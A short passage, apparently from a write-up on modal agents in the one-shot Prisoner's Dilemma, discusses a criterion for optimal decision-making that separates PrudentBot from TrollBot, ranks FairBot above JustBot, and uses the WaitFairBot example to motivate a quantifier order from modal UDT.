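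Barasz and colleagues wanted a criterion that some agents satisfy and others do not, and agrees with intuitions about good decisions. Such a criterion would need a principled reason to exclude TrollBot but not PrudentBot. It would also have to cover some opponents outside the modal class, because otherwise it could not rank FairBot above JustBot. The WaitFairBot example suggests using the quantifier order from the theorem about modal UDT, which lets an agent's theory depend on its opponent. For every m, a PrudentBot with strong enough theories cooperates with Wₘ, but no single PrudentBot cooperates with every Wₘ.
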